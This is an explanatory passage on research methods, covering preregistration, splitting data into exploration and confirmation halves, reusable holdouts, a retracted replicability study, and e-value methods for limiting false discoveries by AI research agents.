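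Lange and colleagues read 122 research articles published in 2023 in *Biometrical Journal* and *Statistics in Medicine*, working backwards from the latest issues until they had at least 50 evaluations from each journal. In all, 115 of the articles evaluated a method on data, and 100 of those used only simulated data for the evaluation. Of the 115, 106 (92%) evaluated at least one method proposed in the same article, and the other nine evaluated only existing methods. One article stated hypotheses, and none called any part of its research exploratory or confirmatory.

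Lange and colleagues suspect that many of these findings are "pseudo-confirmatory", meaning that authors present exploratory results as if they had tested a claim. Authors often wrote that results were "as expected" without having said what they expected.

The survey clearly shows that papers on new methods dominate these journals, although both journals say they are looking for new methods. The survey is weaker evidence that readers are being misled. The missing labels prove little because the field has never used them, and Lange and colleagues chose not to classify the articles as exploratory or confirmatory because that would have been too subjective.

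### Four phases of evidence

Heinze, Boulesteix and colleagues (2022), in *Phases of methodological research in biostatistics*, use the stages of drug testing as a model for how evidence about a method should build up:

- In phase I, researchers argue, usually with mathematics, that the method is valid and might improve on existing ones.
- In phase II, they try it on a few simulated or real datasets, after which others can use it with caution.
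- In phase III, they compare it with its rivals in a wide range of settings, as neutrally as they can.
- In phase IV, they draw on long experience to work out when the method is the best choice and when it breaks down.

One of their examples is a correction by the statistician David Firth. Logistic regression, a standard way to estimate how a factor changes the odds of an outcome, fails if every patient who took a drug survived, because the estimated effect becomes infinite. Firth published a general way to reduce bias in such estimates in 1993, and Heinze and Michael Schemper used it to solve this problem in 2002. Wider tests followed in 2016 and 2017, and a review of the problem's causes and remedies appeared in 2018. The method took 25 years to get from phase I to phase IV. Heinze helped write three of the five papers, so even in this example not all the evaluators were new to the method.

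Few methods get that far. Heinze and colleagues classified 53 articles from one issue each of four journals, putting 26 in phase II, four in phase III and three at least partly in phase IV. Each journal had only one rater, and all the raters found the task difficult, so the exact numbers matter less than the shortage of later phases. For those phases, they suggest publishing a protocol first and having different people generate the data, analyse them and judge the methods' performance.

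### One algorithm, tested three times

Suppose a researcher is developing an algorithm that uses hospital records to predict which patients will be readmitted within a month. The researcher tests 20 versions on five benchmarks, which are public datasets used to compare methods, and keeps the version with the best average score. None of the 20 is actually better than the best existing algorithm.

On any one dataset, luck moves a version's accuracy above or below its rival's, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Averaging over five datasets reduces this to 2/√5, or about 0.9 points. If the versions' luck is independent, the best of 20 will on average be 1.87 standard deviations above zero, which gives an apparent improvement of

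1.87 × 0.89 ≈ 1.7 points.

Chance tends to raise or lower the scores of all versions of one algorithm together, so the true figure would usually be lower. But under the same assumptions, a research agent that tried 2,000 versions would get an apparent improvement of about 3 points.

Trying versions is how people build algorithms, so the author has done nothing wrong so far. A referee could not have approved the 20 versions in advance because the author thought of most of them along the way. The author could still keep a log of the versions, which would let readers estimate how much of the improvement was luck.

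The author then compares the algorithm with its rivals for publication. Reusing the five datasets would carry the illusory 1.7 points into the paper. Five new datasets would remove that error, but the author knows how to adjust the new algorithm and may leave the rivals on their default settings. If careful adjustment adds 1 point, the new algorithm gets an unfair 1-point lead. Registering the datasets and settings would help, and referees could insist on equal treatment. Lange and colleagues would still regard the result as provisional, because the author wouldn't be neutral even with a registered plan.

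Finally, a team with no stake in any of the algorithms compares them. The new one is now fixed and public, so the team can register a protocol that covers:

- the claim it will test, for instance that the algorithm is more accurate than its rivals on records from small hospitals
- how it will choose the datasets, and how many it needs
- how much adjustment each algorithm gets
- what it will do if an algorithm fails to produce an answer.

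Someone could also relabel the algorithms so that the analyst doesn't know which is new. With 50 fresh datasets, the team would have about a 94% chance of detecting a real 1-point advantage at the 5% level, compared with about 14% with three datasets. Lange and colleagues cite a survey of 103 papers from major machine learning conferences, more than 65% of which used three datasets or fewer.

Results-blind review works well at this stage. Referees can judge whether anyone needs the comparison, whether the datasets resemble those that hospitals have, and whether the team has left out a strong competing algorithm. Hospitals choosing software would want to know the result whichever algorithm did best. *Nature Methods*, *Nature Communications* and *Scientific Reports* already accept registered reports that compare established methods or tools, according to Cancer Research UK's *the rise of the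 registered report* (2023).

Even a neutral team can't foresee everything. Some of Lange's co-authors worked on a 2021 comparison of methods for predicting cancer survival from molecular data. They chose the datasets, variables and methods in advance but had to make other decisions later, and a follow-up study found that such decisions could change the results considerably. Lange and colleagues therefore want protocols to include backup plans for common problems.

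An average over 50 datasets may also be hard to interpret. Carolin Strobl and Friedrich Leisch doubt that researchers should ask which method is best for a given set of datasets, partly because it is hard to say what wider population the datasets represent. Researchers could avoid some of this difficulty by writing a protocol to test which kinds of data each method does best on.

### The machine learning workshops of 2020 and 2021

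Some machine learning researchers tried reviewing new methods before anyone had tested them. After a small computer vision trial in 2019, Bertinetto, Henriques and colleagues announced a full pilot at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, in *The pre-registration experiment* (2020). They thought the field relied too heavily on benchmark scores to measure progress and left too many negative results unpublished. The pilot followed the registered report model, with reviewers assessing the experimental design and the argument for expecting the idea to work.

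The organisers held a second NeurIPS workshop in December 2021. According to its website, *Pre-registration in a nutshell*, proposals could be up to five pages long. Authors had to submit them by 19 September and were due a decision on 22 October. They then had until early May 2022 to send in their results, and in a second review, reviewers would check that the authors had made a "good-faith attempt" at the planned experiments.

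The 2020 workshop led to 23 finished papers, published in PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* (2020). Many proposed new methods, for tasks such as generating video or tracking objects, so reviewers could evidently assess plans of this kind. One of the eight contributed talks has no paper in the volume. In 2021 the organisers accepted ten proposals, but dblp's *2nd Pre-Registration Workshop @ NeurIPS 2021, Virtual* lists only three finished papers. The other seven teams may have run out of time, published elsewhere or lost interest after poor results. If poor results were the reason, the workshop solved only part of the problem, because it couldn't publish failures that authors didn't write up.

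*The pre-registration workshop*, by Albanie, Henriques and colleagues, describes the 2020 pilot as successful and reports requests to repeat it. At the second workshop, a panel of the 2020 authors discussed their experience, but no written account of their conclusions seems to exist.

Little followed the preregistration workshops, whose proceedings series ended with the 2021 volume. In *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023) wrote that the workshops did not yet seem to have changed practice. In *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023) proposed a short template for registering studies of predictive models. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (June 2026) still recommended that conferences and journals consider a separate track for preregistered studies. NeurIPS added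 an official track for papers on reproducibility in 2026, but these papers mostly concern whether published findings hold up. The track accepted 16 papers, according to the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge's *MLRC 2026* (2026).

Søgaard and colleagues suggest why the idea may have met resistance. They were responding to van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021), who argued in *Preregistering NLP research* that language technology researchers should adopt registered reports. Søgaard and colleagues present both sides as a dialogue between two invented philosophers. The sceptic says that experiments in the field are quick, so early feedback saves less effort than it would in a clinical trial. The sceptic adds that researchers keep reusing the same datasets, and that if they had to register before the data existed, each dataset could support only one preregistered study. The defender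 replies that large models have made experiments expensive, and that the field needs new test data anyway because it has tailored its methods to the old benchmarks. The defender seems right about the need for new data, but producing them would require funding.

### When the value of a method is that it works

*Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (2024) describes a field in which good performance is often enough to make a paper worth publishing, while researchers may quickly abandon a method that doesn't beat the best existing one. This focus on performance makes some sense, because users want a method that works and have little use for an ingenious argument for one that doesn't. If one in 20 plausible proposals succeeds, a journal that accepts 20 before the experiments are run will publish 19 failures, whereas referees who saw the results could pick the one success.

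The workshop organisers argue that publishing a reasonable idea that failed stops others from trying it. If an idea takes two months to test and three other groups would have tried it, one report could save six months of work. The saving is greatest for obvious ideas and close to zero for eccentric ones. A failure can also be hard to interpret, since the idea may be bad or the code may contain a mistake. Heinze and colleagues want journals to publish negative studies of new methods if the researchers can explain why the method fails. Referees can judge this in advance by asking whether the planned experiments could distinguish a bad idea from a bad implementation.

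The objection also depends on the author's results showing whether the method works. They did for the polymerase chain reaction, because other laboratories could quickly repeat it. Referees who judged that project without seeing the results would have missed the best evidence for it. The hospital algorithm's 1.7 points are much weaker evidence, since they could come entirely from choosing the best of 20 versions. When a new method is only slightly better than its rivals, users learn more from a neutral comparison than from the inventor's paper.

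Journals could keep judging new methods after seeing the results, treat small improvements as provisional, and offer in-principle acceptance to teams that later test the methods. Heinze and colleagues say that funders and journals prefer new methods to comparisons of old ones, and that young researchers need "original" work to get tenure. A guaranteed publication would give a neutral team some reason to spend months testing somebody else's algorithm.

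## Exploring on some data and confirming on the rest

The neutral comparison of hospital algorithms would be fair partly because nobody had used its 50 datasets to build an algorithm. Researchers with a single dataset can do something similar by setting part of it aside. They explore the rest however they like, then test their best idea once on the part they have not seen. This split-phase design is the closest thing to a compromise in the dispute over preregistration. It suits researchers like Rozin, who work out their question as they go along, and it satisfies Wagenmakers, who mainly objects to testing a hypothesis on the data used to form it.

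The drawback is that researchers have less data for each job, and this costs more than one might expect.

### Why exploring does not spoil the test

A careful split has four steps:

1. Somebody divides the data at random. Preferably, a third party keeps one part.
2. The researchers explore the other part freely.
3. They write down a hypothesis, a test and what would count as success.
4. They open the held-out data once, run the test and report the result.

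Take again the useless treatment that seemed to improve sleep. The held-out people had no influence on the choice of that hypothesis, so it has only a 5% chance of passing, as it would in a fresh group. A hypothesis about memory or blood pressure would have had the same chance. The overall chance of a false positive is a weighted sum of these chances:

P(false positive) = Σ P(the researchers choose h) × P(h passes the test) ≤ 0.05,

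where the sum runs over every false hypothesis h that they might have chosen.

It makes no difference to the confirmatory test whether the researchers ran twenty analyses or a million before choosing one, or whether they kept a record. A Bonferroni correction, by contrast, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, a count that researchers often don't have.

The argument requires the two parts of the data to be independent. If pupils from one classroom are in both parts, a noisy afternoon could lower scores in both, and the researchers would appear to confirm a coincidence. They should assign whole classrooms to one part or the other. They can also spoil the test by looking at all the data to decide which outliers to drop, or by trying another idea on the held-out data after the first one fails. Two independent attempts at the 5% level have almost a 10% chance of producing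 a false positive.

A split also can't correct a flaw that affects all the data. In the invented worm project, suppose every dish with the soil bacterium had stood on the incubator's top shelf, where worms survive better whatever they eat. The bacterium would appear to protect worms in both halves of the data, even though the shelf caused the difference.

### What a split costs

Suppose a trial gives 175 people a treatment and another 175 a placebo, and the treatment improves one outcome by 0.3 standard deviations. The trial's power is its chance of detecting that effect. For a two-sided test, a good approximation is

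power ≈ Φ(d√(n/2) − z),

where d is the effect in standard deviations, n is the number of people per group, and z is 1.96 at the 5% level. Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Here d√(n/2) is 2.81, so the power is Φ(0.85), or about 80%. With half the people it is only 1.98, and the power is Φ(0.02), or about 51%.

That is the loss when the researchers already know what to test. Now suppose they measured 20 independent outcomes and don't know which one the treatment improves. They could test all 20 on the full data with a Bonferroni correction, which raises z to 3.02 and gives about 41% power. Alternatively, they could look for the strongest effect in one half of the data and test only that outcome in the other half. The outcome that really improved has to beat the luckiest of the 19 others, and it does so only about 44% of the time. It then has a 51% chance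 of passing the test, so the chance of confirming the real effect is

0.44 × 0.51 ≈ 0.22.

| Strategy | Chance of confirming the real effect |
|---|---|
| Name the right outcome in advance and test it on everyone | 80% |
| Name the right outcome in advance and test it on half | 51% |
| Test all 20 outcomes on everyone, with a correction | 41% |
| Pick the best of 20 in one half and test it on the other | 22% |

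The chance of success is also about 22% if the researchers carry over every outcome that reached significance in the exploration half and correct for multiple testing in the test half. Using a one-sided test for the best candidate raises the chance to about 28%, which is still well below 41%. The researchers can safely do this because the exploration half gives them the direction to test.

So researchers who can list their 20 outcomes should test them all on the full data. They might do even better by testing only their best guess. If they could name the right outcome in advance three times in ten, testing that guess alone on the full data would succeed 24% of the time, slightly more often than the two-sided split.

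But no correction helps with a hypothesis that isn't on the list. Perhaps the treatment works only for people who sleep badly and live alone, and the researchers think of that combination only after plotting the data. If they plotted only part of the data, they can still test the idea properly on the rest, though with less power than the full sample would give.

Effect estimates from the exploration half are also too large. In this example, the best candidate appears to improve by about 0.38 standard deviations on average, because the researchers chose it for its large effect. In the test half, the average improvement is only 0.13, because more than half the time the treatment has no effect on the outcome they picked. Each of those false leads still has a 5% chance of being confirmed, so the researchers confirm roughly one false finding for every eight real ones.

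### Proposals from political science and economics

Fafchamps and Labonne (2017), in *Using Split Samples to Improve Inference on Causal Effects*, propose splitting the data as part of journal review. The people who collect the data send it to a third party, such as a professional association. The researchers clean a version that doesn't show who received the treatment, then get half the data, explore it, present their findings at seminars and submit a paper. Referees can ask for changes, including new analyses. Once the editor accepts the paper, the researchers run the agreed analysis on the other half, and the journal publishes those results.

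In this form of results-blind review, referees can see the unexpected pattern and judge whether it is interesting, which they could not do with an ordinary stage 1 plan. The journal still commits itself before anyone knows whether the pattern will hold up. Referees would have to remember how much an exploration half can exaggerate effects. Even if a treatment in the trial above had no effect, the largest difference among the 20 outcomes in the exploration half would typically be about 0.33 standard deviations, in one direction or the other.

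The scheme also limits the damage from referees' requests. A referee might ask for evidence of why a treatment works, and the authors might search until they find a variable that seems to explain the effect. If they search in only one half of the data, that variable must also pass a test on the other half.

Fafchamps and Labonne compared their method with preregistration in simulations. They assumed 100 possible outcomes, only one of which the treatment affected. Under preregistration, researchers listed ten outcomes and tested those on the full sample. With the split, they tested all 100 on the exploration half, then tested the significant ones on the other half. Both methods included a Bonferroni correction in the final test. For an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, the split had more than 80% power once the total sample exceeded about 3,000 people. For an effect of 0.1, that power required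 10,000 or more.

The better method depended on how likely the plan was to include the right outcome. If the chance was 25%, the split did better with samples above about 700 people. That threshold rose to about 1,500 at 50% and about 2,300 at 75%. When the plan was certain to include the right outcome, preregistration did better.

These results favour splitting partly because the simulated researchers could list only ten outcomes. By the same formulas, a plan that listed all 100 and corrected for all of them would have about 98% power with 3,000 people. The ten-outcome limit is reasonable when the outcomes represent ideas that researchers would get only from seeing the data, but less so when they are spreadsheet columns that anyone could copy into a plan.

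Fafchamps and Labonne also found that splitting the data into equal halves worked better than a 30/70 or 70/30 split. When the sample consisted of groups of 20 people who slightly resembled one another, such as residents of the same village, researchers needed about 5,000 people in total to detect an effect of 0.2 with 80% power. They can manage with fewer if they limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false, instead of trying to avoid even one false finding. In a simulation with ten real effects among the 100, about 2,000 people were enough.

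The economists Michael Anderson and Jeremy Magruder studied a similar approach in *Split-Sample Strategies for Avoiding False Discoveries* (2017). When all the hypotheses were equally plausible and interesting, their improved version of the split detected 90% as many effects as the best possible preregistered plan. That is a much smaller loss than in the trial with 20 outcomes, so the loss from splitting varies a good deal with the sample, the choice of tests and the number of real effects.

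When hypotheses differ in plausibility or interest, Anderson and Magruder recommend that researchers preregister the few they consider most important or most likely, test those on the full sample, and split the sample to look for others. Anderson and Magruder applied this hybrid approach to data from an experiment with community development projects in Sierra Leone and found that it would have led to qualitatively different conclusions.

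Fafchamps and Labonne also suggest combining a plan with a split. In the trial with 175 people per group, the researchers could test their main outcome on everyone at the 4% level, then test one idea from the exploration half on the other half at the 1% level. The chance of any false positive stays at or below 5%. Power for the main outcome drops only from 80% to 77%, and the exploratory idea has about a 28% chance of passing if it is a real effect of the same size.

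Fafchamps and Labonne would let researchers see the full-sample results of their planned tests when they receive the exploration half. That seems unwise, because the researchers could compare the full result with the result in their own half and work out what happened in the half they are not supposed to see. If the planned outcome was sleep, they would also learn something about related outcomes such as mood. It would be safer to withhold the planned results until the researchers have committed to their exploratory test.

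### Using held-out data more than once

Researchers who test an idea on their held-out data and find nothing will want to try another. They learn something about the data from each test and can use it, even unintentionally, to fit the next idea to chance features of that sample.

Suppose a coin toss determined whether each of 1,000 held-out patients recovered, so no algorithm can predict recovery. An analyst invents 400 random prediction rules and checks whether each is right for more than half of these patients. The analyst reverses the rules that are right for less than half, then predicts each patient's outcome by a majority vote of all 400. Each rule is only slightly better than chance on the held-out patients, but voting combines these small advantages. The combined rule will be right for about 69% of the held-out patients, but only 50% of new patients.

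Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a "reusable holdout" to prevent this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). The analyst can do anything with the exploration data but can use the held-out data only through a program. For each question, the program compares the answers from the two sets. If they roughly agree, it returns the answer from the exploration data, which the analyst could have worked out alone. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out answer with random noise added. It can return only a fixed number of these noisy answers.

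Suppose the exploration data also has 1,000 patients and the threshold is eight percentage points. A random rule's scores on the two sets will almost always differ by less than that, so the analyst will learn almost nothing about how the 400 rules did on the held-out patients. If the analyst combines the rules using their scores on the exploration data, the combined rule will be right for about 69% of the exploration patients and 50% of the held-out ones. The program will report about 50%, with noise added.

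The method builds on the group's earlier paper, *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), and on differential privacy, a way of answering questions about a database so that no answer depends much on any one person's record. This protects people's privacy and also makes it hard for an analyst to exploit the peculiarities of a sample.

The held-out data still becomes unreliable after enough use. According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the number of bad hypotheses a reusable holdout can handle grows only with the square of its size. A person working by hand might never reach that limit with a large dataset, but a research agent could query the data much faster. For small studies, the threshold is a more immediate problem. With a threshold of eight points, the program would not reveal that an algorithm's score on the exploration data was four points too high.

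*The Generic Holdout* proposes a simpler rule, under which the analyst learns only whether a hypothesis passed. This works well for someone who needs one true finding and will stop at the first success. While every hypothesis fails, the analyst gets no clue about how to improve the next one and could have written down the whole series in advance, so an ordinary correction for multiple testing is valid. An analyst who wants up to ten attempts can test each hypothesis at the 0.5% level.

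### Sixteen findings and a retraction

In 2023 the journal *Nature Human Behaviour* published what looked like strong evidence for exploring first and confirming on new data. John Protzko and colleagues at four American laboratories had spent six years on the project. UC Santa Barbara's *Social-behavioral findings can be highly replicable, six-year study by four labs suggests* describes how each laboratory explored its usual topics, such as marketing, prejudice or political psychology, and chose findings to test again. Each then ran a large confirmatory study on new participants. The laboratories had agreed to replicate every finding afterwards, whatever the confirmatory study showed. They replicated 16 findings four times each, with about 120,000 participants in all.

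Protzko and colleagues reported that 86% of the replications succeeded and that their effects were on average 97% as large as in the confirmatory studies. In earlier projects that repeated published experiments, the replication effects were about half the original size. The Center for Open Science's *The reforms are working* presented the paper as a sign that preregistration, large samples and open materials can make findings more replicable. Brian Nosek, the center's director, was one of the paper's principal investigators.

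In *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer then reported that the researchers had originally planned to study a "decline effect", the idea that investigating a phenomenon could make it weaker. The researchers found no support for this. They put most of those results in the published paper's supplement and focused the paper on replicability, using measures and analyses that they had not preregistered, although they wrote that they had.

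For *of course its preregistered just give me a sec* (2023), the computer scientist Jessica Hullman searched the project's public files and found analysis plans from 2018 and 2019, but neither seemed to describe the paper's main analysis. She also recounts Bak-Coleman and Devezer's objections to the 86% figure. The figure included laboratories' replications of their own findings, and a replication counted as successful if it was statistically significant in the predicted direction, even if the confirmatory study had not been.

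The journal investigated for more than seven months and retracted the paper in September 2024. Hullman was a reviewer in the investigation and supported the retraction. In *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* (2024), she quotes the journal's stated concerns:

- The paper was not transparent about the hypotheses the project was designed to test, and misstated them.
- The authors had not preregistered the measures and analyses behind the claim in the title, although the paper said they had.
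- They had chosen outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data.
- They had reported data and analyses incompletely.

These concerns are about the paper's general claim about replicability. The researchers tested each finding on new participants, but they settled on the paper's main conclusion after seeing the project's results, and a split protects only the claims that researchers fix before they open the held-out data. None of the concerns involves fabricated data or implies that any of the 16 effects is false, or that it is a mistake to explore on some data and confirm on other data.

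The 97% figure would be weak evidence for the reforms even if it had been preregistered. In the trial with 20 outcomes, the average effect of the chosen outcome fell from 0.38 standard deviations in the exploration half to 0.13 in the test half. If the researchers repeated the test on a third group, the average would again be 0.13, about 100% of the test-half average. Effects shrink on retesting when people select them for being large, but the laboratories had agreed to replicate every confirmatory result, whatever its size. We should therefore expect a figure close to 100% whether or not the original ideas were good.

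Comparing the exploratory pilots with the confirmatory studies would be more revealing. According to Hullman, reviewers had complained before publication that the paper included too little information about the pilots. She also found that the paper was inconsistent about whether "original discoveries" meant the pilot results or the confirmatory ones. If a laboratory had repeated a pilot several times before putting the finding forward, a high success rate would not be surprising.

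The project also combined several reforms, so it could not show which of them helped, as the Center for Open Science acknowledged before the retraction. A later study, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), tested 274 claims from ordinary published work and obtained significant results in the original direction for 55% of them. Comparing that figure with the 86% would be misleading because journals had selected the published claims and the two projects counted successes differently. A fair test would start with a large set of exploratory findings and randomly choose which ones the researchers must confirm on new data before publishing.

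### Where there is little to hold back

Splitting the data is a poor choice when they contain few of the events that matter. Suppose a large trial with equal groups records 12 cases of a rare reaction, 10 of them among people who took the drug. A two-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.04. If the data are split so that each half has six cases, the confirmation half can reach significance only if all six people took the drug. Even if each case has a five in six chance of being in the drug group, all six will be in that group about a third of the time. A safety regulator would do better to look at all 12 cases and then watch for more.

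Researchers who study a single case have no other cases to hold back for confirmation. A psychologist could split one brain-damaged patient's test results to show that the patient's difficulty is consistent, but not that other people with the same injury have it. A historian who develops a theory from half the documents about a revolution and checks it against the rest has still tested it on only one revolution.

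Small archives are also hard to split. If two measurements in a rare disease have a true correlation of 0.38, a study of 40 patients has about a 68% chance of detecting it. After an even split, the 20 patients in the test half give only about a 38% chance. A neurologist who has already read the records can't set aside unseen data anyway. They could publish the pattern they found as exploratory and ask another hospital to check it, or wait to test it on new patients.

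Large public datasets can have the same problem. Fafchamps and Labonne say their method is not yet credible for data such as the US Current Population Survey, because researchers can't prove that they haven't already looked at it. The organisations that run such surveys could hold back part of each new round. Fafchamps and Labonne also advise against splitting a sample that has to be small because the treatment is expensive.

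Even a huge held-out dataset may be useless when a discovery changes what researchers need to measure. Even if Dufay had set aside half of his observations of rubbed glass, he would still have had to hold a piece of copal near the floating gold leaf. When researchers found that bacteria survive ultraviolet light better in daylight, nobody could check this in old records that left out where the plates had stood. In the worm project, the student's observation about worms avoiding food led to a feeding experiment that nobody could have done with stored data.

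When new data are easy to collect, researchers should explore with everything they have and then run a new experiment. Like splitting the data, this tests a hypothesis on observations that did not suggest it, but it also lets researchers choose what to measure and how many subjects they need. A laboratory that can raise another batch of worms in a few days seldom has much reason to hold back half of the first.

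## Whether the split carries over to research agents

A research agent studying a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, can easily confirm a finding on new data because it can collect a thousand more answers in minutes. An agent studying a simulation can work just as fast, whereas a laboratory needs a few days to raise another batch of worms. In such research, the agent does not have to divide a fixed sample.

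An agent's exploration is also easier to keep separate from its tests than a person's. A person who has glimpsed the held-out data can't forget them, but whoever runs an agent can clear its memory or give the test to a second copy that has seen only the written hypothesis. Software can log every query and line of code, including failures that a student might not write down. An outsider with the log could rerun the agent to look for selective reporting.

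Other features of agents make a split less reliable. An agent can easily propose hundreds of hypotheses. Suppose it proposes 500, of which 25 are true, and tests each on fresh data at the 5% level with 80% power. It will confirm about 20 true hypotheses and 24 false ones. Because it runs so many tests, more than half of its confirmed findings will be wrong even though each test works as it should.

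The held-out data may not be new to the agent either. Many public datasets come with a published paper, which may be in the language model's training data. If the agent proposes the paper's main finding and tests it on a random half of the data, the test is unfair, because the finding came from the full dataset, including that half. A false finding that only just reached p = 0.05 in the full dataset has about a 21% chance of reaching significance in a random half, instead of 5%. Data collected after the model's training would avoid this problem.

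Finally, exploration has no natural stopping point in open-ended work. A student runs out of time or patience, but an agent can continue for as long as somebody pays for it. Without a limit set in advance, an agent that fails its confirmatory test can explore a little more and try again.

### How often agents report false patterns

Some of the best evidence on these problems comes from *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, a November paper from Google DeepMind. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested agents that look for patterns in the behaviour of other AI models. In one task, the agent looked for dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English. In another, it looked for prompts that make an image model more likely to produce cats of a certain colour. The other tasks concerned cautious wording, left- and right-handed people in images,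 and the completion of mirror-image patterns. The agents could send the target model between 400 and 900 queries, depending on the task.

Madras and colleagues first ran five methods based on earlier work. In the simplest, the agent prompts the target model to describe its own habits. In the most adaptive, the agent keeps a research log and uses earlier answers to choose each batch of queries. None of the five includes a statistical test, so the agent's reports rest on its own judgment.

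Nobody has a complete list of the real patterns in a model's behavior, so the researchers retested each reported pattern with 100 fresh queries. If a pattern is false, the p-value from its retest is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so about half of all false patterns should have a p-value above 0.5. Real patterns rarely do, so doubling the share of retests with p-values above 0.5 estimates the false discovery rate.

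By this estimate, the five methods had average false discovery rates of 0.4 to 0.95. Rates varied widely between tasks, from 0.08 for one method on a version of the recipe task to 1 for others on some tasks. In one run, the agent asked an image model about itself and concluded that the model would complete fewer than 90% of complicated patterns correctly. In the retest, the model completed 99 out of 100 correctly.

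Madras and colleagues then gave each method half of its queries for exploration and used the other half to test the resulting hypotheses on fresh answers. They kept only the hypotheses that passed a rule designed to hold the false discovery rate to 0.1. The estimated rate fell to 0.02 or less on the text tasks and to between 0.07 and 0.19 on the image tasks. With the same number of queries, the agents made 36% fewer true discoveries on average.

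On the text tasks, the agent with the research log originally reported an average of 7.5 patterns per run, of which four held up. With the split, it reported 3.2, of which three held up. Losing one sound pattern per run to remove nearly all the unsound ones seems a good trade. The experiment's main weakness is that the same agent model proposed and retested the patterns, so a misunderstanding could have affected both the discovery and the check.

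### How e-values work

The rule uses e-values, which measure evidence against a null hypothesis. An e-value is like the payout from a $1 bet against that hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, the bet makes no money on average, so the expected e-value is at most 1. A large e-value is therefore evidence that the null hypothesis is false. One way to convert a p-value is

e = 0.5 × p^(−0.5).

When the null hypothesis is true and p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average of this expression is 1. A p-value of 0.0001 gives an e-value of 50, a p-value of 0.01 gives 5, and a p-value of 1 gives 0.5.

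An agent can collect evidence in batches and multiply their e-values. Two batches with p = 0.01 each convert to an e-value of 5, for a product of 25. The agent can check the running product after every batch and stop at any point, because if the null hypothesis is true, the chance that the product ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. With ordinary significance tests, checking after each of ten equal batches and stopping at the first p-value below 0.05 raises the false positive rate from 5% to about 19%.

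To decide which findings to report, the agent ranks its K hypotheses by e-value. It reports the top k if the kth largest e-value is at least

K / (k × α),

where α is the target false discovery rate. It uses the largest k that meets this condition. Suppose α is 0.1 and the e-values not mentioned in the table are all close to 1:

| Pool size (K) | Hypotheses with an e-value of 50 | E-value they need | Result |
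|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 10 / (2 × 0.1) = 50 | Both pass |
| 10 | 1 | 10 / (1 × 0.1) = 100 | It fails |
| 20 | 2 | 20 / (2 × 0.1) = 100 | Neither passes |

The rule works because each false discovery among k reported findings adds 1/k to the share of findings that are false. Any reported finding has an e-value e of at least K/(kα), so 1/k is at most αe/K. When the null hypothesis is true, e averages at most 1, so each true null hypothesis adds at most α/K to the false discovery rate. There are at most K true null hypotheses, so the total is at most α. The hypotheses don't need to be independent, which helps when an agent tests several overlapping ideas about cats.

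However, the argument requires somebody to fix K beforehand. An agent that allows for 20 hypotheses and tests only ten must still use K = 20, so two e-values of 50 do not pass. It also can't set K by counting its hypotheses at the end, because it might have stopped at a lucky moment. For example, suppose an agent's hypotheses are all false and it places a long-shot bet on each one, where the bet on hypothesis i pays 10i dollars with probability 1/(10i). If the agent stops at its first win and sets K to the number tested so far, the winning hypothesis always passes. An agent that tries up to 30 hypotheses this way will report a false discovery about a third of the time, not a tenth.

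### Exploring with a limited view of the evidence

Madras and colleagues designed a method called DISCO that lets the agent use the number of hypotheses it actually tested. Instead of exploring first and testing afterwards, the agent does a little of each in every round:

1. A selector proposes a new hypothesis or returns to an earlier one.
2. If the hypothesis is new, a fresh agent chooses the statistical test and the null hypothesis before anyone writes a query. These stay the same in later rounds.
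3. A separate copy of the language model writes a batch of queries. It sees the hypothesis and any earlier queries but none of the answers.
4. The target model answers, and the agent runs the test and updates the e-value.
5. The software clears the selector's memory and shows it a table of the hypotheses so far, with the number of rounds spent on each and a label of "weak", "moderate" or "strong" for the evidence.

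The agent in effect preregisters a small study of each hypothesis it comes up with. It stops testing a hypothesis once the e-value reaches 50 or falls below 0.99, or after three rounds. When the queries run out, it applies the e-value rule to every hypothesis it tested. The experiments used a more powerful version of the rule, which multiplies each e-value by a factor calculated from the number of rounds and hypotheses.

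The labels are deliberately vague so that the selector can't distinguish an e-value of 2 from one of 49. It therefore can't stop because a false hypothesis happens to have reached 49. Once the labels are known, the number of hypotheses tested gives no further information about the exact e-value of a false one, so the researchers can simulate the average e-value of a false hypothesis under each label and adjust the final threshold. A false hypothesis may still reach 50, which the selector would see, and the researchers put the chance of this at about 3% per run on average.

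DISCO found an average of 7.1 real patterns per run on the text tasks and 6.9 on the image tasks. A similar method that fixed K in advance found 4.4 and 4.1. DISCO's estimated false discovery rate was about 0.01 or lower. But on the mirror-image task, it found only about one real pattern per run, no more than the fixed-K method.

The researchers also tried giving the selector the exact e-values and details of the target model's answers, which can make the guarantee much weaker. On the image tasks, this version found 6.8 real patterns per run, compared with 7.0 for the restricted version, so hiding the evidence did not make the search noticeably worse.

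This is encouraging for people who want to combine exploration with strict tests, but the researchers had told the agent what kind of pattern to look for. A selector given only "weak", "moderate" or "strong" beside a hypothesis about fur colour could not detect that some of the cats had six legs. It would also miss an unexpected observation like the glow that led Röntgen to discover X-rays.

### Testing on a model that does not exist yet

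Researchers also use language models as measuring instruments, for example to label thousands of texts. They can then p-hack by rewording the instructions until the labels give the result they want. Rerunning the same instructions on the same model offers little protection, because they will probably bias the labels in the same direction. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes confirming the result on a model that nobody has released yet.

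Under this protocol, researchers work out their procedure on current models. They then register the instructions, the settings, the analysis and a rule for which future models are eligible. The rule might set a maximum price or a minimum benchmark score, and it should be precise enough for an outsider to apply. The confirmatory result comes from the first eligible model released after registration.

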